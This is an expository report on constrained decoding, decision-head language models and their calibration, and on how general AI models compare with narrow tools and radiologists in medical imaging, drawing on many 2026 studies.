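P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. A vast number of strings, including "Yes" and "There is a hemorrhage", mean there is a bleed, and each has its own probability. Nobody can add up all these probabilities, so free text doesn't give a hospital a bleed probability to compare with a threshold.

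### Ways to restrict a language model

An output schema lists the fields an answer must have and the values each field may take, such as "hemorrhage: yes or no". If the schema is given only in the prompt, the model may not follow it, in which case the software has to reject the answer or ask again. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. Before each token, the software finds which tokens could continue a valid answer, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

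Language models can very reliably produce valid output when a schema restricts their answers. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, Mallick and Roy (2026) had two generative models extract 25 facts from each of 1,113 oral cancer reports under a schema of allowed values, and no request failed.

A schema doesn't provide a probability unless the model writes one. In *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked some models for a number for each option and rescaled the numbers to add up to one. They cite evidence that such written numbers can be better calibrated than token probabilities but can also be overconfident.

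Single-token readout takes the probabilities directly from the model. Erickson and Salehi labeled the options with letters because the method uses only the first token, which some answers share. For example, "MR Safe", "MR Conditional" and "MR Unsafe", the labels for whether a device can go into an MRI scanner, all begin with "MR". *GLiDE* (2026) describes a prompt that ends with "Answer: (", which makes a letter the natural next token.

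An ordinary language model's last stage scores every token in the vocabulary. A decision head replaces that stage and scores only the listed options, and it can do this for several questions in one pass. Decision models appeared as a commercial category in September 2026, when TypeSafe AI released Jev. *Introducing Clef* presents a similar model, which Cloudflare fine-tuned from the generative model Qwen3.8-27B.

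*StartLux-Decision* (2026) gives a common formula for the probabilities, a softmax over the listed options with an extra parameter T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Developers can fit T on held-out cases to bring the probabilities closer to the actual results. With T = 2, the bleed detector's 88% becomes 73%. But changing T never changes which option has the highest probability, so it would not have made Qwen3.8-27B choose FLAIR, the MRI image type it never picked in Erickson and Salehi's test.

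### What rescaling hides

Suppose a user asks a language model whether a scan shows a bleed, and the software masks every token except "yes" and "no".

| Next token | Model's probability | Reported after masking |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| "no" | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| All other tokens | 0.96 | not shown |

The software reports a 75% chance of a bleed because 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. This is the probability of "yes", assuming the answer is either "yes" or "no". Masking removed the other 0.96 of the probability. This may be harmless if most of it was on "The", as the start of a sentence that would have answered the question. But it may have been on "Unable", as the start of a sentence about a blurred scan. The hospital would see the same 75% for another scan that gave "yes" 0.75 and "no" 0.25 before masking.

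In Erickson and Salehi's study, the server returned only the 20 most likely tokens. For 354 answers from MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, none of the 20 was an option letter, so the researchers gave every option the same probability. On a yes-or-no question, the result is 50%, which looks like doubt about the scan even though the model had not answered in the required form. These were less than 1% of the answers, but a hospital would want to know which ones they were.

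A developer who uses token probabilities can record the total probability of the answers outside the list, which the software discards, and send a case to a person when that total is high. This check isn't possible with a decision head, because it scores only the answers on the list.

The developer can also add an option such as "cannot tell", but this helps only if the model chooses it when it should. Mallick and Roy asked whether cancer had invaded the bone, and included "bone not resected" as an option for operations that removed no bone. Tev1, a decision model from Together AI, never chose that option. It answered "not involved" for all 532 reports where "bone not resected" was correct. Its accuracy on the question was 50.3%, but it gave its answers an average probability of 84.5%.

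### Probabilities that depend on the list

In a softmax, the odds between options a and b are exp(zₐ − z_b), where zₐ and z_b are their logits. Adding a third option doesn't change those odds as long as the two logits stay the same. A narrow classifier's classes don't change after testing, but a decision model can take the list of options as part of its input, so changing one option may change the logits of all the others.

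Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with 299,463 calls to Jev. They gave it short texts, such as messages to a bank, and offered the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. On texts where both original labels were plausible, adding the third typically changed the odds between them by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Even an irrelevant news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 options, the factor reached 2.8. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) also found that added options changed the odds in both models it tested.

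A factor of 1.7 can turn a 70–30 split into 80–20 or 58–42, enough to move an answer across a threshold. Few of these additions changed the top answer, so the problem mainly affects users who act on the probability. Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This removed nearly all of the effect, but the option with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

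The order of the options can matter too. *ThinkJev* (2026) corrects for this by moving every option through every position and combining the results.

Jev's answers hardly changed when other questions were in the same request, but this isn't true of every decision model. Mallick and Roy asked Nimble, from Bespoke Labs, for each tumor's T category, which describes its size and extent. On a sample of 200 reports, Nimble was right 85% of the time when a request contained two questions and 49% when it contained 25. A test result therefore applies only to the model with the exact questions, options and grouping that were tested. A hospital that adds a fifth answer to a list of four has to test the other four again.

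### Calibration error and selective answering

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Each bin of answers with similar confidence counts in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers a probability of 0.95, and 54 of them are right. It gives another 40 answers a probability of 0.70, and 24 of them are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

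A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If 2% of scans show a bleed, a program that reports "no bleed, 98%" for every scan has an ECE of zero but finds no bleeds. Averaging over many questions can also hide poor calibration on one of them. Tev1's ECE was 0.026 over all 25 questions but 0.370 on bone invasion.

Selective answering means acting on a model's confident answers and passing the others to a person or a stronger model. Mallick and Roy simulated this by sending Tev1's answers with a probability below 0.94 to the generative model GLM-5.3-flash. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 98.2%, close to the 98.6% that GLM-5.3-flash reached alone, and only 38% of the answers went to the larger model. Selective answering would save much less work if a person had to open every report with an answer below the threshold, because at least 89% of reports contained one at every threshold from 0.8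 upward.

### Four decision models on 86 medical tasks

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest medical test, with 179,111 cases and 2.4 million answers. They tested four models, Jev 1.14, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, and Cloudflare's Clef and smaller Clef-flash, without training any of them on the tasks. Eight of the 86 tasks were translations, which they used only to compare languages. The table gives the average AUROC on the other 78, taking the best model's score for each task.

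| Type of task | Number of tasks | Average AUROC | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 16 | 0.94 | US licensing examination questions, 0.99 |
| Understanding a text | 13 | 0.93 | Findings stated in chest X-ray reports, 1.00 |
| Clinical judgement from a text | 6 | 0.83 | Urgency of emergency patients, 0.82 |
| Image type, anatomy and quality | 12 | 0.89 | Type of scan, 1.00 |
| Findings on two-dimensional images | 22 | 0.84 | Pneumonia in children, 0.96 |
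| Findings on CT and MRI volumes | 9 | 0.69 | Clots in the lung arteries, 0.54 |

These figures are slightly better than a hospital could expect, because they use the best model chosen after seeing the results, and a hospital would have to choose in advance. On CT and MRI volumes, the four models' individual averages ranged from 0.64 to 0.68.

The models did well when a text stated the answer but badly when they had to find it in an image volume. Their AUROC was below 0.60 on four of the nine volume tasks, including spine fractures and prostate cancer. The poor volume results were partly due to the interface, which accepted at most four images per request. The researchers therefore sent one slice every 3 to 10 mm and combined the results, so a small finding could fall between slices. Combining the slices in other ways hardly changed the results.

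Published results on the same data were available for 61 tasks, and many of these results came from models trained for the task. The best decision model matched or beat the best published result on 13 of 26 text tasks, with a median difference of 0.01 in favor of the published systems. It did so on only 8 of 35 image tasks, where the median gap was 0.17. These results are a good argument for trying a decision model on text tasks before paying to build a narrow classifier, but they favor the narrow classifier for images. Some of the public data may have been in the decision models' training data, which would inflate their scores, particularly on text.

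Clinicians or expert annotators did better than the best decision model on 6 of the 10 tasks that allowed a comparison. Triage nurses chose the correct urgency level out of five for 85% of emergency patients, and the best model did so for 56%. A scoring rule for genetic variants was right 95% of the time, compared with 73% for the best model. Both tasks required the model to weigh several facts against each other in a single pass.

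The probabilities were also more reliable on text than on images. The median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05–0.07 for text and 0.11–0.17 for images, depending on the model. When Yang and colleagues withheld the less confident half of the answers, accuracy rose from 76–83% to 96–99% on text and from 66–70% to 79–91% on images. A person would have to handle the withheld half, which contains most of the errors. For example, a model that is right on 80% of all cases and 98% of its confident half is right on only 62% of the rest.

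The researchers compared three of the decision models with generative models of the same family on 32 tasks. The decision models took 0.34 to 0.44 seconds per request. The generative models, most of which reasoned before answering, took 11 to 76 times as long and cost 2 to 22 times as much. But their balanced accuracy, which gives each possible answer equal weight, was 3 to 5 percentage points higher. On five tasks that required clinical judgement, the generative versions of Clef and Clef-flash were 11 and 15 points more accurate than the decision versions.

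Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off outside medicine. On 87 tasks that required a single judgement, Jev was right 72.6% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons first, was right 81.1% of the time. For a hospital that has minutes to decide and sees a few cases a day, saving a fraction of a second hardly justifies losing several points of accuracy. The time saved matters more when labelling a million old reports.

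On the same 1,089 examination questions, the models' accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points lower in German than in English, and 20 to 39 points lower in Yoruba. Clef-flash dropped from 93% in English to 54% in Yoruba. Each question had the same four possible answers in every language, but an error rate measured in English is a poor guide to how often the models will be wrong in Yoruba.

Yang and colleagues conclude that decision models are ready to extract information from clinical text. Mallick and Roy's results support this only for some facts. Tev1 found all 464 reports of cancer growing around nerves, but only 16 of the 33 that described cancer at the cut edge of the removed tissue, a finding that can change a patient's treatment. It also missed about half the tumors that had grown more than 10 mm deep. The generative models did much better on depth because they copied the measurement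 from the report and ordinary code put it in a category, while the decision models had to read, convert and compare it in one step. Tev1 and Nimble are small early models, and the researchers had not tuned the questions.

### The same model with and without a decision head

Erickson and Salehi compared Clef with Qwen3.8-27B, its backbone, on seven radiology tasks. They turned off Qwen's reasoning and used single-token readout so that both models gave probabilities for the same options. The two performed about equally well on text but differed more on images, where Qwen answered "yes" far too often.

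| | 18 findings on chest CT | 11 tube and line labels on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| True share of "yes" | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen's share of "yes" | 88% | 65% |
| Clef's share of "yes" | 19% | 3% |
| Qwen's ECE | 0.436 | 0.255 |
| Clef's ECE | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| Qwen's accuracy | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Clef's accuracy | 77.8% | 87.1% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because Clef did no better than a program that always answered "no", which would be right about 83% of the time on the CT findings and 87% on the X-ray labels. Clef never answered "yes" to any of the five rarest X-ray labels. Yet its AUROC was 0.749 on the CT findings and 0.812 on the X-rays, so its probabilities contained information that its yes-or-no answers did not use. A hospital could recover some of that information by setting a lower threshold for each rare finding.

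Part of Qwen's 88% may come from how the researchers handled the CT scans. They asked about each slice separately and used the highest "yes" probability from about 48 slices, so one wrong answer about a slice could produce a "yes" for the whole scan. But Clef's answers went through the same procedure, and it answered "yes" about as often as it should have.

Clef made the clearest gain in identifying the type of MRI image. It was right on 88.8% of the scans, compared with Qwen's 61.5%, and recognized 90 of the 100 FLAIR images. But it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.349 compared with Qwen's 0.168, because its probabilities were too low for how often it was right.

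Neither model gave usable decisions about motion in brain MRI scans. Motion can blur a scan so badly that the patient needs another. The choices were "none or minimal", "moderate" and "severe". Of 436 scans, 70% had moderate or severe motion, but Qwen labeled every scan "none or minimal" and Clef labeled 99.3% that way. Both models gave "none or minimal" a lower probability as the motion got worse, so a different threshold might help. Averaging over about 42 slices may also have hidden motion that was visible on only a few.

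The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the decision head, because Clef ran in a more compressed form than Qwen on the image tasks, and on different server software. Other studies have found smaller or mixed benefits. When Yang and colleagues compared Clef and Clef-flash with their backbones on 20 tasks, using the same answer options, neither decision model was significantly better overall, though both were better calibrated. Five of 16 significant advantages disappeared or reversed after the researchers corrected for the backbone's preference for certain options. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) found that Nimble was better calibrated than its backbone on sorting user requests but much less accurate on financial sentiment.

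Clef's speed advantage also comes mostly from skipping reasoning. With its reasoning off, Qwen was faster than Clef on single questions, but Clef was 2.9 times as fast on reports with 18 questions, which it answered together. A hospital that already runs a generative model could therefore get much of the benefit by reading the model's token probabilities and using local cases to correct its biases. Erickson and Salehi recommend a few hundred labelled cases per task for either kind of model.

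### What restriction secures

A fixed list guarantees that every answer has a valid format, so other software can use it without interpreting text. However, the system may still refuse to answer. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused 4,008 questions (1.3%) in Yang and colleagues' study. Valid answers can also contradict each other. For 34 patients, Nimble reported that no lymph node contained cancer but that cancer had spread beyond the wall of a node, which is impossible. Simple rules can catch such contradictions because the possible answers are known in advance.

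A readout or decision head also gives the hospital a score to which it can apply a threshold, and any fixed list of answers lets it count errors. Being able to count errors is the strongest reason to restrict a general model. Because every report had one recorded answer on whether there was cancer at the cut edge, Mallick and Roy could show that Tev1 missed 17 of 33 such cancers. The list made these misses easy to count but did not prevent them.

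Nor does restriction keep a model calibrated at a new site. If bleeds and healthy scans look the same at both hospitals and only their frequency changes, the correction follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Here π₁ is the old prevalence and π₂ the new one. Suppose a model is well calibrated on a test set in which half the scans show a bleed, and it gives one scan an 80% probability of a bleed, or odds of 4 to 1. In a department where 2% of scans show a bleed, the same scan's odds are 4 × 0.0204, or about 0.08, so the probability is 7.5%, not 80%.

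Iqbal and colleagues simulated changes in frequency on five sets of short texts. Averaged over 2,000 changes, Jev's calibration worsened by at most one percentage point more than a fine-tuned narrow classifier's. The changes harmed both, and they found no sign that decision models are especially fragile. Correcting the probabilities without labels helped on the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated, but recalibrating on labelled cases helped far more. A real move between hospitals can also change the scanners and the patients, and Bayes' rule for prevalence doesn't correct for those changes.

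A fixed list also can't stop misleading text in the input from pushing a model toward the wrong answer on the list.

Once a hospital has labelled local cases to set its thresholds, it could use them to train a narrow classifier instead. Iqbal and colleagues found that a fine-tuned classifier overtook Jev on hate speech with 100 to 250 labelled examples, but on one set of user requests it didn't clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set. For a task like hate speech detection, the few hundred cases that Erickson and Salehi recommend for checking a decision model might be enough to train a classifier to replace it.

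## Accuracy in radiology

Researchers can test how well a general model reads images by comparing it with a narrow tool, comparing it with radiologists, or measuring whether radiologists do better when they use it. The results can differ: a model might miss more fractures than a narrow tool but still help a tired doctor. Outperforming most radiologists in a test also doesn't guarantee that a model will add much to their daily work.

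No published study appears to have tested a cleared narrow product and a current general model on the same scans, which is the comparison a hospital would most want. The nearest studies either use a research classifier as the narrow tool or quote a narrow tool's accuracy from a different test set. Newer versions have also replaced most of the general models these studies tested.

### Narrow tools and general models on the same task

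The closest match is a German study of children's wrist X-rays. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, asked general models that had not been trained on the task to find fractures. The models did worse than a conventional neural network trained on this kind of image. That network seems to have been a research baseline, so the result doesn't show how general models compare with any product a hospital can buy.

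Lung nodules are small round spots that may be early cancer. Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework*, tested nine models on 83 chest X-rays from Moscow, 38 of which showed a nodule. CT scans had confirmed which patients had nodules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most accurate of the large general models, found 12 of the 38 nodules, a sensitivity of 31.6%, and had a specificity of 93.3%. BiomedCLIP, which learned from 15 million captioned images in research articles, found 28 nodules, but its specificity was 68.9%.

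In other studies that Khovanova and colleagues cite, narrow nodule detectors reached sensitivities of 76.6% to 87.5% and specificities of 88.7% to 96%. Differences between the test sets could explain part of the gap between these detectors and the general models, but probably not a sensitivity less than half that of the detectors. The large general models were old, however, with none released after February 2025.

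MedRAX, which tied with BiomedCLIP for the highest accuracy, uses a language model to call specialized image tools. It found 21 nodules with a specificity of 84.4%. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) describes GSCo, another attempt to combine general and specialized models. GSCo is based on the premise that general models are flexible but often lack the precision to diagnose specific diseases.

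Newer general models are better at ranking images, but they can still be poor at deciding which ones to flag. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. The study used 1,500 images for each of three findings: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). Half the images in each set showed the finding. The models answered "present" or "absent" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, which the researchers used to calculate AUROC.

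GPT-5.4 had the highest AUROC on all three findings, from 0.836 to 0.883. Yet it flagged only about 32 of the 750 X-rays with edema.

| Model | Edema: sensitivity | Edema: specificity | Effusion: sensitivity | Effusion: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | at least 97.7% | 42.4% | at least 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.6% | 46.1% | 39.6% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 24.1% | 67.3% | 80.4% |

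In a set of 1,000 X-rays, 50 of which show edema, GPT-5.4 would catch about two cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 49 but raise about 721 false alarms. GPT-5.4 has a high AUROC, so it would catch many more cases with a lower threshold set on local scans. However, someone who types the question into a chatbot gets the default answer, without that adjustment.

For context, the researchers quote the AUROCs of CheXNeXt, an older narrow classifier: 0.831 for an enlarged heart, 0.924 for edema and 0.901 for effusion. GPT-5.4 scored 0.859, 0.836 and 0.883. The two systems were tested on different images and labels, so the figures don't show which is better. They suggest that, except possibly for edema, GPT-5.4's main weakness compared with a narrow tool may be its threshold rather than its ability to rank images.

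General models can also miss emergencies. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* reports that ChatGPT-5 labeled as normal 30–50% of the children's X-rays that showed a pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung), mostly subtle cases. *Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification on CT Imaging* cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which deep-learning detectors of bleeding in the skull had a pooled sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 94%. ChatGPT's sensitivity of 89.9% and specificity of 84.8% at the Indian hospital were not far below that, but the researchers had picked the CT slices for it.

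### General backbones trained for a task

A general model can outperform a narrow one when developers train it further for a particular task. *Pillar-0 (2025)* describes a pretrained radiology model from the University of California that its developers adapted to predict lung cancer risk from CT scans. They compared it with Sybil, a narrow model for the same prediction, using the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by how soon they develop the disease. On a 0–100 scale, Pillar-0 scored 3.0 points higher than Sybil on scans from a large American screening trial, 5.9 higher at Massachusetts General Hospital and 1.9 higher at a hospital in Taiwan. For brain hemorrhage, Pillar-0 passed an AUROC of 0.95 with a twentieth of the data that the next most efficient model needed.

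These are the developers' own figures, but they fit what Zhu and colleagues found with their head CT backbone. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, a paper on Google's MedGemma, notes that a task-specific classifier built on the model's internal representation may perform better than asking the model to write an answer. The poor zero-shot results are therefore a reason not to rely on a chatbot's reading of a scan, but they have little bearing on devices such as Aidoc's, which use a fine-tuned general model to produce fixed outputs.

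RADAR is the strongest evidence for a general model without separate training for each finding. 新智元 reports that RADAR averaged an AUROC of 0.904 for 17 acute conditions on 27,267 emergency CT scans, although its developers had not trained it specifically for emergency use. Aidoc's fine-tuned body CT device exceeded 0.95 on all 11 of its findings. The scans and conditions differed, so the gap may not be due to the fine-tuning.

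The same laboratory's narrow cancer models read scans taken without dye, on which radiologists can hardly see early pancreatic tumors. In a retrospective test on 20,530 people, PANDA, the pancreas model, found 31 lesions that doctors had missed. COCA, the colon model, found five missed cases among 27,433 people. Nobody has compared RADAR with these models on the same images, because RADAR needs scans taken with dye.

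Narrow products also perform unevenly. Morton's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* describes a comparison in which three commercial products all had moderate to high accuracy on simple fractures but limited accuracy on multiple fractures and dislocations. The result of testing a general model against a narrow product would therefore depend partly on which product the researchers chose and how hard the cases were.

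### General models against radiologists

Patients in intensive care often have a breathing tube, a feeding tube and a line into a large vein. A chest X-ray shows whether each is in the right place, and a feeding tube that has gone into the lung can kill. Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4,813 expert-labelled chest X-rays.

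Some models were fairly good at detecting devices. Gemini found 91.2% of the breathing tubes, with a specificity of 88.7%. But none could reliably detect whether a device was misplaced. The best model found seven of the 38 misplaced feeding tubes, and Claude found none. Of 347 misplaced central venous lines, the best model found about 101 and Claude about seven.

Two radiologists then read 377 of the X-rays, including every one that showed a misplaced breathing or feeding tube. They used laptops and the same compressed images the models had received. Both scored higher than all three models on every task, and 33 of the 42 differences were statistically significant. Both radiologists had a balanced accuracy of at least 95% in detecting whether a feeding tube was present, compared with 69% for the best model. The radiologists were co-authors of the study, though they had not seen the correct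 answers or the models' outputs. They often disagreed about which feeding tubes were misplaced, so identifying misplaced feeding tubes is hard for people too.

This is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models. Prompt wording also made a large difference. On a sample of 103 X-rays, GPT-4o found 32% of breathing tubes with a short prompt and 80% with one telling it to reason step by step. A study that uses only one prompt may therefore badly misjudge a model.

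RADAR did much better against radiologists. In a test with 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, its average accuracy was higher than that of all but three senior radiologists. RADAR had trained on the kind of scan it was tested on, while the models in the tube study had no special training for X-rays of tubes. The term "general model" covers both, which is one reason broad claims about whether AI beats radiologists are hard to assess.

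General-purpose models look better when judged by examination scores. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 59 of 65 questions about X-rays and 63 of 71 about CT scans. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports rapid progress on the Japanese specialist examination, from 45% for GPT-4 Turbo with Vision in 2023 to 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and higher still for Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5.1 did not score significantly higher with the images than without them, so its score is little evidence of how well it interprets images.

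An examination question also narrows the search. The image is usually chosen because something is visible on it, and the text may hint at what that is. A radiologist in an emergency department has to find the few abnormal scans among many normal ones.

Rankings also change with the type of scan. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* tested five models on questions about liver, lung and brain scans from cancer patients. Accuracy ranged from near chance to 81%. The larger MedGemma model, which Google adapted for medicine, scored highest on liver CT but only 47% on the brain scans, below every model not specialized for medicine.

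### Radiology's Last Exam

The best-known test of general models against radiologists is Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The first version, described in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* in September 2025, required readers to name the diagnosis in 50 difficult cases from several types of scan. Board-certified radiologists were right 83% of the time and trainees 45%. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 all did worse than the trainees, and the best model scored about 30%.

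Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%. Singh (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, calls it the first generalist model to beat the trainees. He describes the cases as deliberately skewed towards complex problems that radiologists struggle with. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model would misdiagnose half of a hospital's patients, and it doesn't show how often the model would raise false alarms on normal scans.

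RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and also tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each answer comes with a confidence from 0 to 4, and a model may answer "I don't know". A high-confidence answer earns 10 points if it is correct and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000 points.

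Under these rules, a model that answered every case with full confidence and got 60% right would score 400 points, gaining 1,200 for the 120 correct answers and losing 800 for the 80 wrong ones. A model that answered only half the cases, all of them correctly, would score 1,000 despite getting fewer cases right.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the highest-scoring of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the radiologists. The CRASH Lab says several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Models trained specifically for medicine were among the worst at declining. They tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

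The lab does not appear to have published scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The best score on the first version of RadLE rose from about 30% to 51% in two months, so the newest models may well have narrowed or closed the remaining gap. Closing it would not show how they compare with a narrow bleed detector, because RadLE tests diagnosis on selected hard cases, while the detector looks for one disease among routine scans.

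Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real cases with images, each containing a feature known to mislead a reader who relies on familiar patterns. All the systems did poorly, and models from different companies missed the same findings and chose the same wrong plans. Overall scores can hide these failures. Because models can share errors, a hospital that uses a second general model to check the first may get less protection than it expects.

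### Report drafts in an emergency department

A system that drafts reports must select which findings to mention. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five such systems with radiologists at Seoul National University Hospital. The chest X-rays came from 478 emergency patients with fever or respiratory symptoms, all of whom also had a chest CT the same day.

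The models were AIRead, a commercial product from the Korean company Soombit.ai, and the open models Lingshu, MAIRA-2, MedGemma and MedVersa. Each model drafted its report from one frontal X-ray, with no patient history or earlier images. Three chest radiologists rated the drafts and the hospital's original reports without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Reports with an unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Acceptable with at most minor edits | Hallucinations | Clear language |
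|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | not stated |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

The study counted information as a hallucination if it could not have come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. Clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy. Lingshu's drafts were among the clearest, but 43% of the ratings they received included a serious miss.

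AIRead did better than the radiologists, but that result calls for caution. The two senior authors work at Soombit.ai. The hospital's reports were also very short (a median of five words), and some of the radiologists who wrote them were covering extra shifts during a national strike by junior doctors. Before the strike, residents had written most of the reports. The comparison is with busy emergency care at one hospital, and a radiologist with more time might have written fuller reports.

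For individual findings, the researchers used CT as the reference standard. They used software to extract the findings mentioned in each report, then checked them against the CT scan.

| Finding on CT | Patients | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (a hazy or solid area in the lung) | 257 | AIRead: 77.8% sensitivity, 70.6% specificity. Lingshu: 16.3% and 89.1% |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | MedGemma: 71.8% sensitivity, 75.0% specificity. Lingshu: 21.3% and 90.2% |
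| Enlarged heart | 75 | Sensitivity from 69.3% to 86.7%, specificity from 61.5% to 87.3% |
| Emphysema | 84 | Sensitivity from 2.4% to 20.2%, specificity from 94.7% to 99.2% |
| Miliary nodules | 10 | No model found any |
| Free air in the abdomen | 1 | No model found it |

Miliary nodules are tiny spots scattered through the lungs and can be a sign that tuberculosis has spread. Free air in the abdomen can mean that the bowel has burst. Lingshu also missed all nine cases of pneumothorax.

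Some of these findings may have been invisible on the X-ray. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, radiologists rechecked X-rays for 3,573 abnormalities that CT had confirmed and could see only 55.4% of them. Lim and colleagues did not make that check, so their figures may underestimate how well the models read what was there. The radiologists also did poorly on rare findings. A draft that leaves out free air is still dangerous for the patient, even if the X-ray didn't show it, because the doctor may be reassured by the report.

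Report-writing models can also report findings without relying on the relevant part of the image. In *ORGANIC-3D*, Fayad and Mei (2026) erased organs from CT scans and found that existing models dropped at most 69% of their findings about the missing organ.

### Breakthrough designations

The FDA has given breakthrough designations to several systems that draft reports. Cognita received one in March 2026, Aidoc in June for its chest X-ray system First Read, and Harrison.ai in November.

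The designation is for devices that could more effectively diagnose or treat a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. The device must also meet a criterion such as using a breakthrough technology or having no authorized alternative. The company then gets more contact with FDA reviewers during development and priority when it applies to sell the device.

A company still needs the FDA's authorization to sell a designated device. The FDA grants the designation because a device is promising, often before the company has finished its main tests. The designation shows that the agency thinks report drafting could matter enough to justify extra attention, but it does not establish how many cancers the system misses, how often it reports findings that aren't there, or whether radiologists catch its errors.

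The FDA publishes no decision summary at this stage, so the accuracy figures in a company's announcement are the company's own. *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model (2026)*, a June press release, reports that the model passed the short-case part of a British specialist examination and that no other model the company evaluated did. Passing is a real achievement, but a hospital can't determine from it the model's sensitivity for a small pneumothorax.

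Other developers expect to move more slowly. Stanford's Merlin was trained on 15,331 abdominal CT scans, along with diagnosis codes and reports, and *Merlin (2024)* describes tests on 44,098 scans from three outside sites. According to NIH, Merlin's developers hope to get approval for simpler tasks first and still plan to improve its report writing.

### Whether AI improves radiologists' work

A model that is less accurate than a radiologist can still help the radiologist if the two make different mistakes. In a reader study cited by Güzel and colleagues, a narrow tool raised radiologists' accuracy in spotting misplaced breathing tubes from 79.3% to 89.0%. RADAR increased radiologists' sensitivity in its reading test and cut their average reading time by 30.7%. Nobody seems to have compared radiologists using a narrow tool with radiologists using a general model on the same task.

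Benefits found in a reader study may shrink in practice. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Pediatric Fracture Detection and Diagnostic Revisions* (2026) describes a prospective study of a narrow fracture tool in a children's emergency department. The tool was highly accurate, and doctors revised fewer diagnoses the next day when they used it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nor was there a significant change in the time patients spent in the department or the number of calls to senior doctors. There were few serious mistakes to prevent, so the tool had little room to improve care.

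The best evidence from clinical practice is still for a narrow tool, the one tested in the MASAI trial. General report-drafting systems have shown gains in speed, such as 15% at Northwestern, but a faster report is an improvement only if it is at least as accurate. RADAR's reading test measured both speed and accuracy, but under test conditions.

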